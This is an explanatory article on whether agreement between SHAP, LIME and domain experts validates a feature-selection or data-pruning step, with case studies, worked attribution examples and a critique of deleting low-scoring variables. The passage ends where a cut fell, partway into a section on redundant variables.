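# Does agreement between SHAP, LIME and domain experts validate a feature-selection or data-pruning step?

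## The check and what it is used to show

Feature selection and data pruning both shrink a dataset before a predictive model learns from it. In a table with one row per patient and one column per measurement, feature selection removes some measurements for every patient, while data pruning removes some patients, usually because an algorithm has flagged their records as noisy, mislabelled or repetitive. Teams use these methods to save computing time, to avoid collecting measurements that add little, or to keep a model from learning noise. They need some assurance that they have not removed data that mattered.

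Some teams seek that assurance by training a model on the remaining data and running SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) or LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), two explanation tools that score how much each variable, or column, contributed to the model's output. They then compare the highest-scoring variables with those that specialists in the field would expect. If the list looks right to an agronomist or a neurologist, the team concludes that the pruning was sound.

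Column removal can be drastic. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a project to predict dementia from the health records of the UK Biobank cohort, started with 7,977 candidate variables. The researchers computed SHAP scores in five rounds, each on a different split of the data, removed every variable that scored zero in all five, and passed the rest to a slower selection algorithm. An expert who reads the final list of variables can at least notice that an expected one is missing. The expert can't detect removed rows this way, because the columns stay the same and a ranking of them doesn't show which cases were removed.

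### Attributions, faithfulness and plausibility

SHAP and LIME both start from a single prediction and assign each variable a number, called an attribution. SHAP divides the gap between the prediction and a baseline, roughly the model's average prediction, into one contribution per variable. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes LIME as fitting a simple linear model that approximates the original model near the case being explained.

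A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. SHAP users commonly obtain a global explanation by averaging each variable's absolute attribution over many cases. LIME is local by design, and Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) use it only for local explanations in *Explainability in action*, which compares explanation methods on four medical datasets.

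*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be good. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. The paper illustrates the difference with an imaginary tool that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who used the tool would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

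Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model, since if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. They wrote about language-processing software, but the argument applies equally to tabular data about crops or patients. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can measure it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions and may disagree.

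### A soybean-yield study

A 2025 study of soybean yields contains every step of the check. The researchers wanted a quicker way to clean large tables of time-series sensor readings. Their framework had three parts: an algorithm to find and deal with low-quality samples, SHAP and LIME to validate the outcome, and a language-processing module that they left for future work.

Each soybean yield record came with a grid that had the days of the growing season along one side and the daily measurements along the other. The researchers treated these grids as small images and gave them to image-recognition networks such as ResNet, a widely used design. These networks slide small filters across an image and learn which local patterns, such as a hot, dry fortnight in this data, go with which outcome. For yield prediction, the last layer produces a single number instead of a category.

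After pruning and training, the researchers ran LIME on one sample and SHAP on 100. LIME ranked soil moisture and temperature highest, while SHAP ranked rainfall and fertilizer highest. The researchers wrote that the resulting map "aligns with agricultural knowledge, validating the pruning strategy". Neither the abstract nor the conclusion gives an expert count or a score for expert agreement. The knowledge seems to be the general fact that crops need water, warmth and nutrients, and many lists of weather and soil variables would align with that.

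The researchers do not name the dataset their variables come from. *Pattern Based Multivariable Regression using Deep Learning (PBMR-DP)* (Francis, Herrera-Gerena and colleagues, 2022) turned soybean data of the same shape into images, and its first and last authors also wrote the 2025 study. The 2022 data came from a yield-prediction competition and held seven daily weather variables over 214 days: precipitation, relative humidity, two measures of sunlight and three surface temperatures.

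Khalilzadeh, Kashanian and colleagues, who came third in the competition, describe its 93,028 training records in the same way in *A hybrid Deep Learning-based approach for Optimal Genotype by Environment Selection* (2023), adding only the maturity group, genotype, state, location and year. Neither description includes a column for soil moisture or fertilizer, and SHAP and LIME can only score inputs that the model received. If the 2025 study used the competition data, two of its four leading variables have no corresponding column. The authorship and the shape of the data suggest that it did, but the researchers may well have had another source. Most agronomists would agree that soil moisture matters to soybeans whichever data the study used, so their agreement could not have exposed the problem.

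The accuracy figures also need care. The researchers claim a 25% reduction in training time and a 25% improvement in predictive accuracy. In their tables, one error falls from 0.24 to 0.2245, a drop of about 6.5%, but the printed improvement is 25%. Another error is presented as improved, but as printed the pruned model did worse, with an error of 0.298 against a baseline of 0.035, more than eight times as large. The baseline may have a misplaced decimal point, since 0.35 would make the change a fall of about 15%.

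The researchers also ran the framework on synthetic data with 10 noise variables, of which 2 remained after pruning. This is arguably the most informative part of the study, because they knew the right answer in advance and didn't need an agronomist to supply it. One limit is that noise variables are columns, whereas the abstract describes removing poor samples, which are rows. Another is that counting the remaining noise variables shows only how much useless data the pruning kept, not whether it discarded anything useful. The researchers warn that aggressive pruning may remove rare but informative samples, such as an unusual sensor reading that signals failing equipment.

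### How much expert there is in the check

Medical studies follow the same pattern, though the amount of actual expert opinion in them varies. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk prediction for symptomatic ischemic cerebrovascular disease based on ultrasound indicators*, built a stroke-risk model from the records of 626 patients with carotid artery plaques. Under the heading "Feature validation", they compared the model's variables with those selected by LASSO (a regression method that shrinks weak coefficients to zero), ranked them with SHAP, and interpreted the ranking using prior clinical knowledge. That knowledge came from their own reading of the literature, and they report no rating by outside clinicians.

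*Explainable AI-Enhanced Ensemble Protocol Using Gradient-Boosted Models for Zero-False-Alarm Seizure Detection* compared SHAP and LIME with each other and with known physiology. The two tools' lists of variables overlapped by 0.239 on average, where 0 means no variables in common and 1 means identical lists. At that overlap, two lists of twenty would share seven or eight variables. The researchers nevertheless took the overlap as a sign that the models had picked up stable, physiologically grounded features of seizures.

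Some teams do count how many variables fit clinical knowledge. In *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (2026), a clinical review judged 18 of the 20 leading variables in a model for APDS, a rare immune disorder, to be directly consistent with the disease. The exceptions were tetanus and rhonchi, a rattling sound in the lungs. A count like this is an improvement because readers can see how much agreement there was and where it failed. But the researchers then said that clinical context could plausibly explain both exceptions, which left no variable on the list that counted against the model.

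### Four claims in one

When a team says that expert agreement has validated a pruning step, it may mean any of four things:

- The explanation is faithful to the model.
- The kept variables suffice for prediction.
- The removed material was not needed.
- The kept variables drive the outcome in the world.

The truth of one does not guarantee the truth of the others, and they call for different evidence.

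An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model makes its predictions, and researchers can test this without asking anyone to judge the list of variables. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) tested six models by deleting the five variables that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted probabilities moved by 18.3 percentage points on average, and 22.5% of the predictions flipped. Deleting five variables at random moved the probabilities by 4.7 points and flipped 5.2% of the predictions. LIME's rankings did nearly as well as SHAP's, at 16.3 points and 17.8%. This is good evidence that the scores identified variables the models relied on, but it doesn't show whether the models should have relied on them.

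Expert approval is a poor substitute for such a test. In a worked example from Chen and colleagues, the model predicted a risk of 0.92 for a 68-year-old patient, against a baseline of 0.32, so the SHAP values should sum to 0.60. The five values the researchers list (ulcerated plaque +0.38, stenosis +0.35, new blood vessels in the plaque +0.22, multiple plaques +0.19, age −0.11) sum to 1.03. Diabetes, the only other variable in their ranking, would have to contribute −0.43, even though the patient had diabetes and the researchers describe it as a risk factor. On the log-odds scale, which SHAP software often uses for classifiers, the values should sum to about 3.2, and the figures fit no better. The researchers called the outcome "highly consistent with clinical consensus". It may match what clinicians believe about arteries, but that agreement does not show that the SHAP values add up to the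 model's prediction.

A team has to compare models to find out whether the kept variables suffice. In *A machine learning-based model for assessing community-acquired pneumonia severity*, the researchers ranked 24 variables by mean absolute SHAP and cut them back step by step to a single one, training a new model each time. They compared each model with the full one on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. They chose the smallest set without a statistically significant drop in AUC, then evaluated that model in a separate validation cohort. A small sample can hide a real loss, so the lack of a significant drop does not prove that performance was unchanged. But the procedure does address whether the kept variables suffice, and it does not use clinicians' views of the variables.

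The claim that the removed material was not needed is stronger, although it sounds the same. Average error can stay level while a model gets worse at some rare type of case, and an algorithm that looks for unusual rows may remove exactly those cases. With columns, domain knowledge can be used to justify either keeping or removing a variable. Chen and colleagues found no predictive value in the thickness of the carotid artery wall, a measure that population studies have found useful in primary prevention. They explained its absence by arguing that other mechanisms dominate in patients who already have plaques. That may be correct, but if the variable had stayed in the model, the population studies could have been cited to justify it. *Partitioned feature selection*, on predicting depression, makes the more general point that explanations produced after training do not by themselves establish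 whether a selected subset of variables preserves the clinically meaningful structure of the symptoms.

The causal claim is the most ambitious of the four, and it often appears as practical advice. The soybean researchers suggest that rainfall's dominance in the SHAP results could guide improvements to irrigation. That advice assumes that water drives yield in those fields, and doesn't just help a model predict it. On the competition data, Khalilzadeh and colleagues measured importance by the change in prediction error and found that location mattered most, ahead of maturity group, year and genotype. A location code has no effect on a plant, so it presumably predicts yield as a proxy, a variable correlated with the actual causes, which here would be soil, climate and farming practice.

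Qureshi and colleagues compared their models' leading variables with published risk factors and, with unusual caution, called this a "descriptive plausibility check", which offers evidence of face validity but does not support causal or clinical conclusions. Their results on caesarean sections suggest that this caution was wise. SHAP ranked domestic violence among the important variables, while TabNet, a neural network with built-in importance scores, favoured newspaper reading and the household's toilet facility. The researchers could still describe the variables as qualitatively consistent with research on maternal health, partly because household conditions reflect wider social and economic risks.

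## How SHAP and LIME compute their scores

In the soybean study, SHAP and LIME put different variables at the top. The difference doesn't have to come from a mistake, because the two tools do different calculations on the same model. A small invented model can show both. It predicts how many more bushels per acre a plot will yield than an untreated plot, using two yes-or-no variables. Variable a is 1 if the plot has irrigation and 0 if it doesn't, and variable b does the same for fertilizer. The model is:

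f = 4a + 2b + 2ab

Irrigation alone adds 4 bushels, fertilizer alone adds 2, and having both adds another 2, for a total of 8. Half the plots have irrigation and half have fertilizer, independently of each other, so the four kinds of plot are equally common. Their predictions are 0, 4, 2 and 8, which average 3.5. The case to explain is a plot with both treatments.

### SHAP step by step

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley devised a method in cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players who contribute unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on this method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treating the variables as players and the prediction as the payoff.

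The calculation starts with the value of a subset S of the variables, written v(S). This is the model's average prediction when the variables in S keep their values from this case and the others vary. When both variables vary, v(S) is the overall average, 3.5. When only irrigation is fixed at 1, it is 6, the average of 4 and 8. When only fertilizer is fixed at 1, it is 5, the average of 2 and 8. When both are fixed at 1, it is the model's prediction for this case, 8.

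A variable's marginal contribution is the change in value when it is added to a subset. Irrigation contributes 2.5 if it is added first (6 − 3.5) but 3 if fertilizer is already there (8 − 5), because of the bonus for having both. SHAP averages these contributions over the possible orders, so irrigation's score is 2.75. Fertilizer contributes 1.5 if it is added first and 2 if it is added second, so its score is 1.75.

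With d variables, the SHAP value of variable i is:

φᵢ = Σ { |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! } × { v(S ∪ i) − v(S) }

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The first bracket is a weight, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain as the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the variables are put in random order. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i. With two variables, both weights are one half.

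SHAP scores always sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. Here 2.75 + 1.75 = 4.5, which is 8 − 3.5. In a clinical example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the average risk is 10% and a patient's risk is 15%, so SHAP might assign +2 points to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1 to current medication. The 68-year-old patient's stroke-risk scores did not add up this way.

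Lundberg and Lee call the summation property local accuracy. They proved that, for a given v, Shapley's formula is the only one with this property and two others. The others are that an absent variable gets no credit, and that a variable's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the variable contributes at least as much as before to every subset. But the proof leaves the choice of v open, as Sarpong and Commey point out, and different choices can give different scores.

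The usual global score is the mean absolute SHAP value, which across the four kinds of plot is 2.5 for irrigation and 1.5 for fertilizer. The ordinary mean would be zero for both, because each treatment raises the prediction where it is present and lowers it where it is missing.

### KernelSHAP

Computing exact SHAP values requires evaluating v for every subset of the variables, and d variables have 2ᵈ subsets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 variables, or roughly a million subsets. For random forests and other models built from decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to avoid evaluating every subset. For other models, the usual approximation is KernelSHAP.

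KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. It takes a sample of subsets, estimates v for each, and fits a linear formula that predicts v from which variables are present. The coefficients are the scores. Each subset counts in the regression with this weight, in which C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size:

π(S) = (d − 1) / { C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) }

With ten variables, a subset of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five. The formula gives the empty and full subsets infinite weight, so the software makes the fit exact for both, which is why KernelSHAP scores also sum correctly. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression on all the subsets returns the exact SHAP values.

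In the example, the fit must start at 3.5 and end at 8, so the two coefficients must sum to 4.5. The single-variable subsets give 2.5 for irrigation and 1.5 for fertilizer, which sum to only 4. Least squares splits the missing 0.5 equally, which again gives 2.75 and 1.75.

### Two ways to treat absent variables

The definition of v(S) says that the other variables "vary", and there are two common ways to vary them. Suppose SHAP holds rainfall at a high value and treats humidity as absent. It can draw humidity from all the days in the data, or only from days with similar rainfall. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call the first approach interventional and the second observational. If xₛ stands for the known values and Xᵣ for the remaining variables, the two definitions are:

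- Interventional: v(S) = E{ f(xₛ, Xᵣ) }
- Observational: v(S) = E{ f(xₛ, Xᵣ), given that Xₛ = xₛ }

The observational and interventional versions agree when the variables are independent, as in the example above. Suppose instead that farmers always irrigate and fertilize together, so that half the plots have both treatments and half have neither. The average prediction becomes 4. In the observational version, knowing whether a plot had one treatment tells us whether it had the other, so v is 8 for either variable alone and each gets a score of 2. The interventional version still pairs irrigation with fertilizer values from all the plots. It gives irrigation 2.5 and fertilizer 1.5, but these scores depend on the model's predictions for plots with only one treatment, and no such plots exist.

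A second model, g = 8a, ignores fertilizer but makes the same predictions as f on every plot that exists. Observational SHAP still gives irrigation and fertilizer 2 each, but interventional SHAP gives irrigation 4 and fertilizer 0. No data from these farms could distinguish the two models, so the difference in their interventional scores comes entirely from their predictions for the impossible plots.

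Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a common case in which an analyst adds a third variable that is the product of the first two. Interventional SHAP fixes the first two and draws the third from elsewhere in the data, so the product is almost always wrong. The model was not trained on such cases, but its outputs for them still affect the explanation. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between interventional and observational SHAP a catch-22, because the observational version needs a model of how all the variables relate to each other and can assign importance to variables that the model being explained never uses.

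Chen, Janizek and colleagues showed this second effect with health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero. Observational SHAP gave it a nonzero score because it is correlated with variables the model used.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that the right version of SHAP depends on the purpose. One test used a loan-default model and set each applicant's highest-scoring variables to their average values one at a time, up to ten. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when the variables were chosen by their interventional scores. This supports interventional SHAP for describing a particular model, which the paper calls being "true to the model". The paper favors observational SHAP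 when the model is only a means of finding relationships in the data.

Most people use the interventional version, sometimes without choosing it. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, which is the observational version, but KernelSHAP estimates them by assuming that the variables are independent. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg say in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) that the interventional version is more widely used because conditional distributions are hard to sample from. They also show that a model's behaviour outside the real data can hide its use of a variable, which matters to anyone who deletes low-scoring columns. TreeSHAP offers both an interventional version and one that estimates conditional averages from the trees, so two analysts can run "SHAP" on the same forest and get different numbers.

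The scores also depend on the background data, the sample that supplies values for absent variables. If a team used only irrigated plots as background for the original example, irrigation would score 0 and fertilizer 2. The model and the plot would be the same, but the plot would now be compared with other irrigated plots.

### What a SHAP value means

Kumar and colleagues suggest reading a set of SHAP values as an answer to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" For the treated plot, the question is why the prediction is 8 rather than the average of 3.5. But no plot has a prediction of 3.5, so the values don't compare the treated plot with any real plot. Each score also averages several effects, such as what irrigation adds when fertilizer is unknown and what it adds when fertilizer is present. Kumar and colleagues doubt that this average is a sensible summary.

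Some of their examples show that a score can be far from what a reader might assume. In one, a model multiplies independent variables that each average zero, and every variable gets an equal share of the prediction whatever its value. If two variables have values of 1 and 100, the prediction is 100 and each variable gets 50.

Another of their models predicts 2 − (x − 1)² from a single variable x with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2, and the average prediction is 0, so the SHAP value of x is +2. A prediction of 2 is the highest this model can make, so any change in x would lower it, but that person might take the positive score as a reason to raise x further.

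Duplicate columns also change the scores. Suppose the plot data record fertilizer twice, once from the farm and once from the supplier, and the two columns always match. Under Kumar and colleagues' formulas, the observational scores become 2.83 for irrigation and 0.83 for each fertilizer column. The two fertilizer columns together get 1.67, down from 1.75 for the single column, although the predictions haven't changed.

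Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of importance. Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that the interventional and observational versions each have a clear meaning in the right context. This is a good answer to the catch-22, but it doesn't address the objection to averaging. It is safest to read a SHAP value literally, as a share of the gap between one prediction and the average prediction over a stated background dataset.

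### LIME step by step

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of the case being explained and gets the model's prediction for each one. It then fits a simple linear model to these predictions, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

The linear model g minimises the weighted squared error:

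Σ π(z) × { f(z) − g(z′) }²

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is a simplified version of it in 0s and 1s, and π(z) is the copy's proximity weight, which falls exponentially with its squared distance from the case. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues allow only a fixed number of variables. They choose these with the lasso, the same shrinking regression the stroke researchers used, and then fit the coefficients by least squares.

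*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) details the steps that LIME's software adds for tables. By default, the software divides each continuous variable into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. For each of 5,000 copies, it picks a bin at random for every variable and draws a value from within that bin. The linear model's inputs record only whether each variable landed in the same bin as the original case (1) or a different one (0). Because the software picks each variable's bin separately, the copies lose any correlation between variables. LIME therefore queries the model on impossible combinations, as interventional SHAP does.

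Irrigation and fertilizer have only two values each, so they need no bins, and LIME's copies of the treated plot are split equally among the four combinations. If every copy has equal weight, the slope for irrigation is the average prediction with irrigation minus the average without it, or 6 − 1 = 5. Likewise, the slope for fertilizer is 5 − 2 = 3. The fitted line has an intercept of −0.5, so it predicts 7.5 for the treated plot. The model predicts 8, but LIME doesn't require the intercept and slopes to add up to the model's prediction.

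Proximity weights change the slopes. If w is the weight of a copy with one treatment changed, relative to an unchanged copy, the slopes are 4 + 2/(1 + w) for irrigation and 2 + 2/(1 + w) for fertilizer. A narrower kernel makes w smaller, so the slopes approach 6 and 4. These are the amounts the prediction for this plot drops when one treatment is removed, from 8 to 2 without irrigation and from 8 to 4 without fertilizer.

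| Calculation for the plot with both treatments | Irrigation | Fertilizer |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| LIME, equal weights | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| LIME, default kernel width (1.06) | 5.22 | 3.22 |
| LIME, kernel width 0.5 | 5.76 | 3.76 |
| LIME, limit of a very narrow kernel | 6.00 | 4.00 |

### What LIME's settings change

The kernel width determines how far from the case a copy can be and still count. The default is three quarters of the square root of the number of variables. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, think this is simply the value that worked best in the developers' experiments. They add that a good width is difficult, if not impossible, to choose without already knowing the shape of the model near the case. In the plot example, width changes only the size of the slopes, but in other cases it can also change their direction. When Garreau and von Luxburg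 varied the width for a model trained on wine data, one variable's coefficient switched sign.

Very narrow kernels cause another problem in practice because the software adds a small penalty on large coefficients. The penalty has almost no effect at ordinary widths. But at a width of 0.2, the altered copies of the treated plot have so little weight that the penalty dominates the fit, and the slopes fall to about 0.03 and 0.02 instead of approaching 6 and 4. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths partly because all the coefficients vanish at very small ones.

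The random seed determines which copies LIME draws. *S-LIME* (2021) reports a test on breast-cancer data that explained the same random-forest prediction many times, using 1,000 new copies each time. The five variables LIME selected changed from run to run. Stadler and colleagues warn that LIME can even show a variable raising the prediction in one run and lowering it in another. Fixing the seed makes the output repeatable by reusing the same random draw, but the output still depends on that draw.

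Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients converge as the number of copies grows. In the plot example with equal weights, the irrigation slope has a standard error of about 0.1 with 100 copies and 0.014 with 5,000. That example is easy because it has only two variables, though, and *S-LIME* points out that it is hard to know in advance how many copies will be enough. KernelSHAP has a milder form of the same problem whenever it samples subsets instead of using them all.

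Without bins, a coefficient is a slope that measures how much the prediction changes as the variable rises. With bins, it compares the case's own bin with the other bins, so a positive coefficient for temperature means that this temperature range goes with higher predictions than the others. Garreau and von Luxburg note that two cases in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random noise, while two nearly identical cases on either side of a boundary can get quite different ones. According to *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), binning also makes the copies resemble the whole dataset more than the neighbourhood of the case, so the local focus has to come from the proximity weights.

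LIME's scores also depend on the number of bins it divides each variable into. Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain a linear model with ten variables, each spread evenly between −10 and 10. LIME gave clear coefficients with four bins per variable, but nearly all of them fell to zero with five, for the same case and the same model. The case lay near the middle of each range, so with an odd number of bins it landed in the central one, where the variable's average value matches its average across all the other bins. LIME therefore detected no difference between the central bin and the rest, however strongly the model relied on the variable.

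### Two questions about one model

SHAP and LIME give different numbers for the treated plot because they measure different things. SHAP divides up the 4.5-bushel difference between this plot and the average plot. LIME estimates how much the prediction changes when a treatment goes from absent to present, giving most weight to plots like this one. With equal weights, LIME compares irrigated plots with unirrigated ones, 6 bushels against 1. SHAP's first comparison shows a smaller gap, 6 against 3.5, because it compares irrigated plots with all plots, half of which are irrigated.

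SHAP and LIME can also rank the features differently. Suppose 90% of plots have irrigation, still independently of fertilizer. The average prediction rises to 5.5, and the SHAP values for the treated plot become 0.55 for irrigation and 1.95 for fertilizer. Irrigation's value is low because nearly every plot has it, so it does little to distinguish this one. LIME still ranks irrigation first at any kernel width. With a narrow kernel, its slopes still approach 6 for irrigation and 4 for fertilizer, because removing irrigation would lower this plot's prediction by as much as before.

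SHAP ranks fertilizer first and LIME ranks irrigation first, and both rankings are correct for the same model. An agronomist could find either list reasonable, depending on whether they were asked what makes this plot unusual or what it most depends on. Something similar may have happened in the soybean study, but the researchers also ran the two tools on different numbers of samples, which alone could produce different lists.

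### Neither tool consults the outcome

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places SHAP and LIME in a group of 26 methods that simulate removing variables and measure what happens to the model. One way the paper sorts these methods is by what they measure. SHAP and LIME both measure the model's prediction, while some others measure its prediction error, which requires knowing the true outcome. SAGE, for example, applies Shapley's formula to a model's average error over a dataset and scores each variable by how much it helps the model predict correctly.

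In SHAP, every v(S) is an average of model predictions. LIME fits its linear model to the predictions f(z), where an ordinary regression would use real outcomes. If the treated plot yielded only 1 extra bushel at harvest instead of the predicted 8, its SHAP values would still be 2.75 and 1.75, and its LIME slopes would not change.

Real outcomes affect the scores only indirectly, through the model's training. Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore describe such explanations as accounts of associations the model has learned, which may not be causal. Those associations may not even be real. If someone shuffled the yields among the plots before training, the model would learn nothing true about irrigation or fertilizer, but SHAP would still divide every prediction exactly and LIME would still return its slopes.

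## Whether a low SHAP score means a variable can be dropped

SHAP scores describe a model's predictions, but teams often use them to decide which columns to delete. They usually train a model on all the variables, rank the variables by mean absolute SHAP, and keep the top k or everything above a cutoff. Bhattacharjee and colleagues collected examples of such rankings from scientific papers. One group studying ageing picked the top 20 of 48 biological measurements, and another studying wastewater treatment picked the top 4 of 32. A third group, predicting alcohol misuse from brain images, counted a variable as significant if its score was at least twice the average. Most of these researchers used the ranking to decide what to examine more closely, which is less risky than deleting the rest.

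Dropping a variable because its SHAP score is low relies on two assumptions that can each be false: that a low score means the model hardly uses the variable, and that a variable the model hardly uses has no useful information to add.

### A zero score for a variable the model uses

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a model with two variables and placed all the real data on a ring. The model's predictions vary with both variables around the ring, yet the first variable's SHAP value is exactly zero at every point on it. Interventional SHAP combines values from different rows, so its scores also depend on predictions for points off the ring. The researchers chose those predictions so that the first variable's contributions cancelled out.

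A smaller invented example shows the cancellation. A farm has equal numbers of plots with three crop varieties. Varieties A and B grow only on clay, and variety C grows only on sand. The model predicts these extra bushels per acre:

| Soil | Variety A | Variety B | Variety C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay | 2 | 1 | 2 (no such plots) |
| Sand | 0 (no such plots) | 5 (no such plots) | 2 |

The average prediction for the real plots is 5/3. For a plot of variety A, adding variety first lowers the average to 4/3, because SHAP pairs variety A with sand a third of the time. Adding variety after soil raises the prediction from 5/3 to 2. These contributions, −1/3 and +1/3, average to zero, so variety scores zero. The contributions also cancel for variety B (+2/3 and −2/3) and variety C (+1/3 and −1/3).

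Variety therefore has a mean absolute SHAP of zero, although it is the only reason the model predicts 2 for the clay plot with variety A and 1 for the clay plot with variety B. SHAP attributes the difference to soil, which gets +1/3 on the variety A plot and −2/3 on the variety B plot, even though both plots are clay.

Such an exact cancellation is unlikely to happen by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found theirs with a linear program, an optimisation method that held the SHAP values at zero while making the predictions differ as much as possible. But someone could arrange one on purpose, and the paper cites earlier work by Slack and colleagues that used predictions outside the data to make an unfair model look fair. A partial cancellation can happen without planning, and could lower a variable's score in any model trained on correlated variables.

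### Shuffling the columns

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a fix that takes only a few lines of code. Before running SHAP, the analyst shuffles each column of the data independently, so every variable keeps its own values but loses its connection to the others. The analyst then computes SHAP on the shuffled table, using its rows both as background data and as the cases to explain, and averages the absolute scores as usual.

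For the farm, a large shuffled table would contain all six combinations of soil and variety. Variety's mean absolute SHAP would then rise from 0 to 0.44, close to soil's 0.49.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the full set of such combinations the extended support. They proved that a variable's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the model's predictions there do not depend on the variable. They also proved a bound for scores that are small but not zero. Suppose the predictions lie between 0 and 1, there are d variables, and a variable's mean absolute SHAP on the shuffled distribution is at most ε. Then there is a function g that ignores the variable and stays close to the model f:

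E{ (f(X*) − g(X*))² } < d²ε

Here X* is a shuffled row. A similar bound, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values badly.

The bound weakens quickly as the number of variables grows. For any model with outputs between 0 and 1, a constant prediction of 0.5 already has a mean squared gap of at most 0.25. With 100 variables, the theorem gives a tighter bound only if the score is below 0.000025. The bound also averages over shuffled rows, and real rows may be a small part of these when the variables are strongly correlated. A score of exactly zero across the extended support avoids this problem because it covers every combination, including the real ones.

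Even then, the guarantee applies only to the fitted model. The earlier model g = 8a ignored fertilizer on farms that always irrigated and fertilized together. Fertilizer would score zero after shuffling too, but a model that used only fertilizer could have predicted those yields equally well. Dropping fertilizer does no harm there as long as irrigation is kept.

Missing a signal is more serious when no other column carries it. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, simulated 600 cases with 1,000 variables, ten of which carried real signals. They trained XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. In a single SHAP run, four real signals ranked first to fourth and a fifth ranked twelfth. Four others scored zero, including the one the researchers had made strongest. If the trees never used that variable, shuffling the columns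 would not raise its score, and the theorem would correctly imply that this model doesn't need it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer the repair to people who already discard variables by SHAP score, and they say that better methods of elimination exist.

### Two games

SHAP's neglect of the outcome is only part of the difficulty. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, show that Shapley's formula can mislead even when the value of a subset is how well a model performs with only those variables. They use two small games, in which the players stand for variables:

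| Players included | Taxicab game | Secret-holder game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 and 3 | 10 | 7 |
| All three | 10 | 10 |

In the taxicab game, three players share a ride, and players 1 and 2 live on the way to player 3's home. The fare depends only on who lives farthest away, so player 3 riding alone would owe the full fare of 10. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. Player 1 adds 3 to the fare when first in the order and nothing otherwise, which averages to 1 over all orders. Player 2 likewise adds to the fare only in orders where player 3 comes later. If the players were variables and the fare were model performance, a rule that keeps the top two variables, or all those that score above zero, would keep at least one that adds nothing to the best model.

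The secret-holder game is more worrying for anyone deleting low scorers. Player 1 is worth nothing alone but raises the value from 7 to 10 when it joins either of the others. Players 2 and 3 are substitutes, so together they are worth 7, the same as either one alone. The Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4. Dropping player 1, the lowest scorer, cuts the value of the full group from 10 to 7, while dropping either player 2 or player 3 leaves it at 10.

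Player 1 scores badly because its contribution to the empty set is zero, and that contribution gets a third of the weight. Fryer and colleagues point out that the Shapley value weights very small subsets heavily, even if nobody would use a model that small.

They also looked for the secret-holder pattern in simulated data. The outcome depended directly on variables 2 and 3, and on the products of variable 1 with each of them. They tried 6,561 combinations of coefficients, and the pattern appeared only in narrow bands where the product terms were slightly stronger than the direct effects. In one such case, the two best pairs both included variable 1 and had a value of 0.34, compared with 0.27 for the pair of variables 2 and 3. Yet variable 1 had the lowest mean absolute SHAP, at 0.97 compared with 1.52 and 1.48 for the other two. SAGE, which uses prediction error, also ranked it last. So the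 failure can occur with real models, though this simulation gives no reason to think it is common.

### Redundant variables at the top of the list

A variable can also score low because another variable carries the same information. The Markov boundary of an outcome is the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about that outcome. A team that wants a small, sufficient set of columns would ideally keep exactly these variables.

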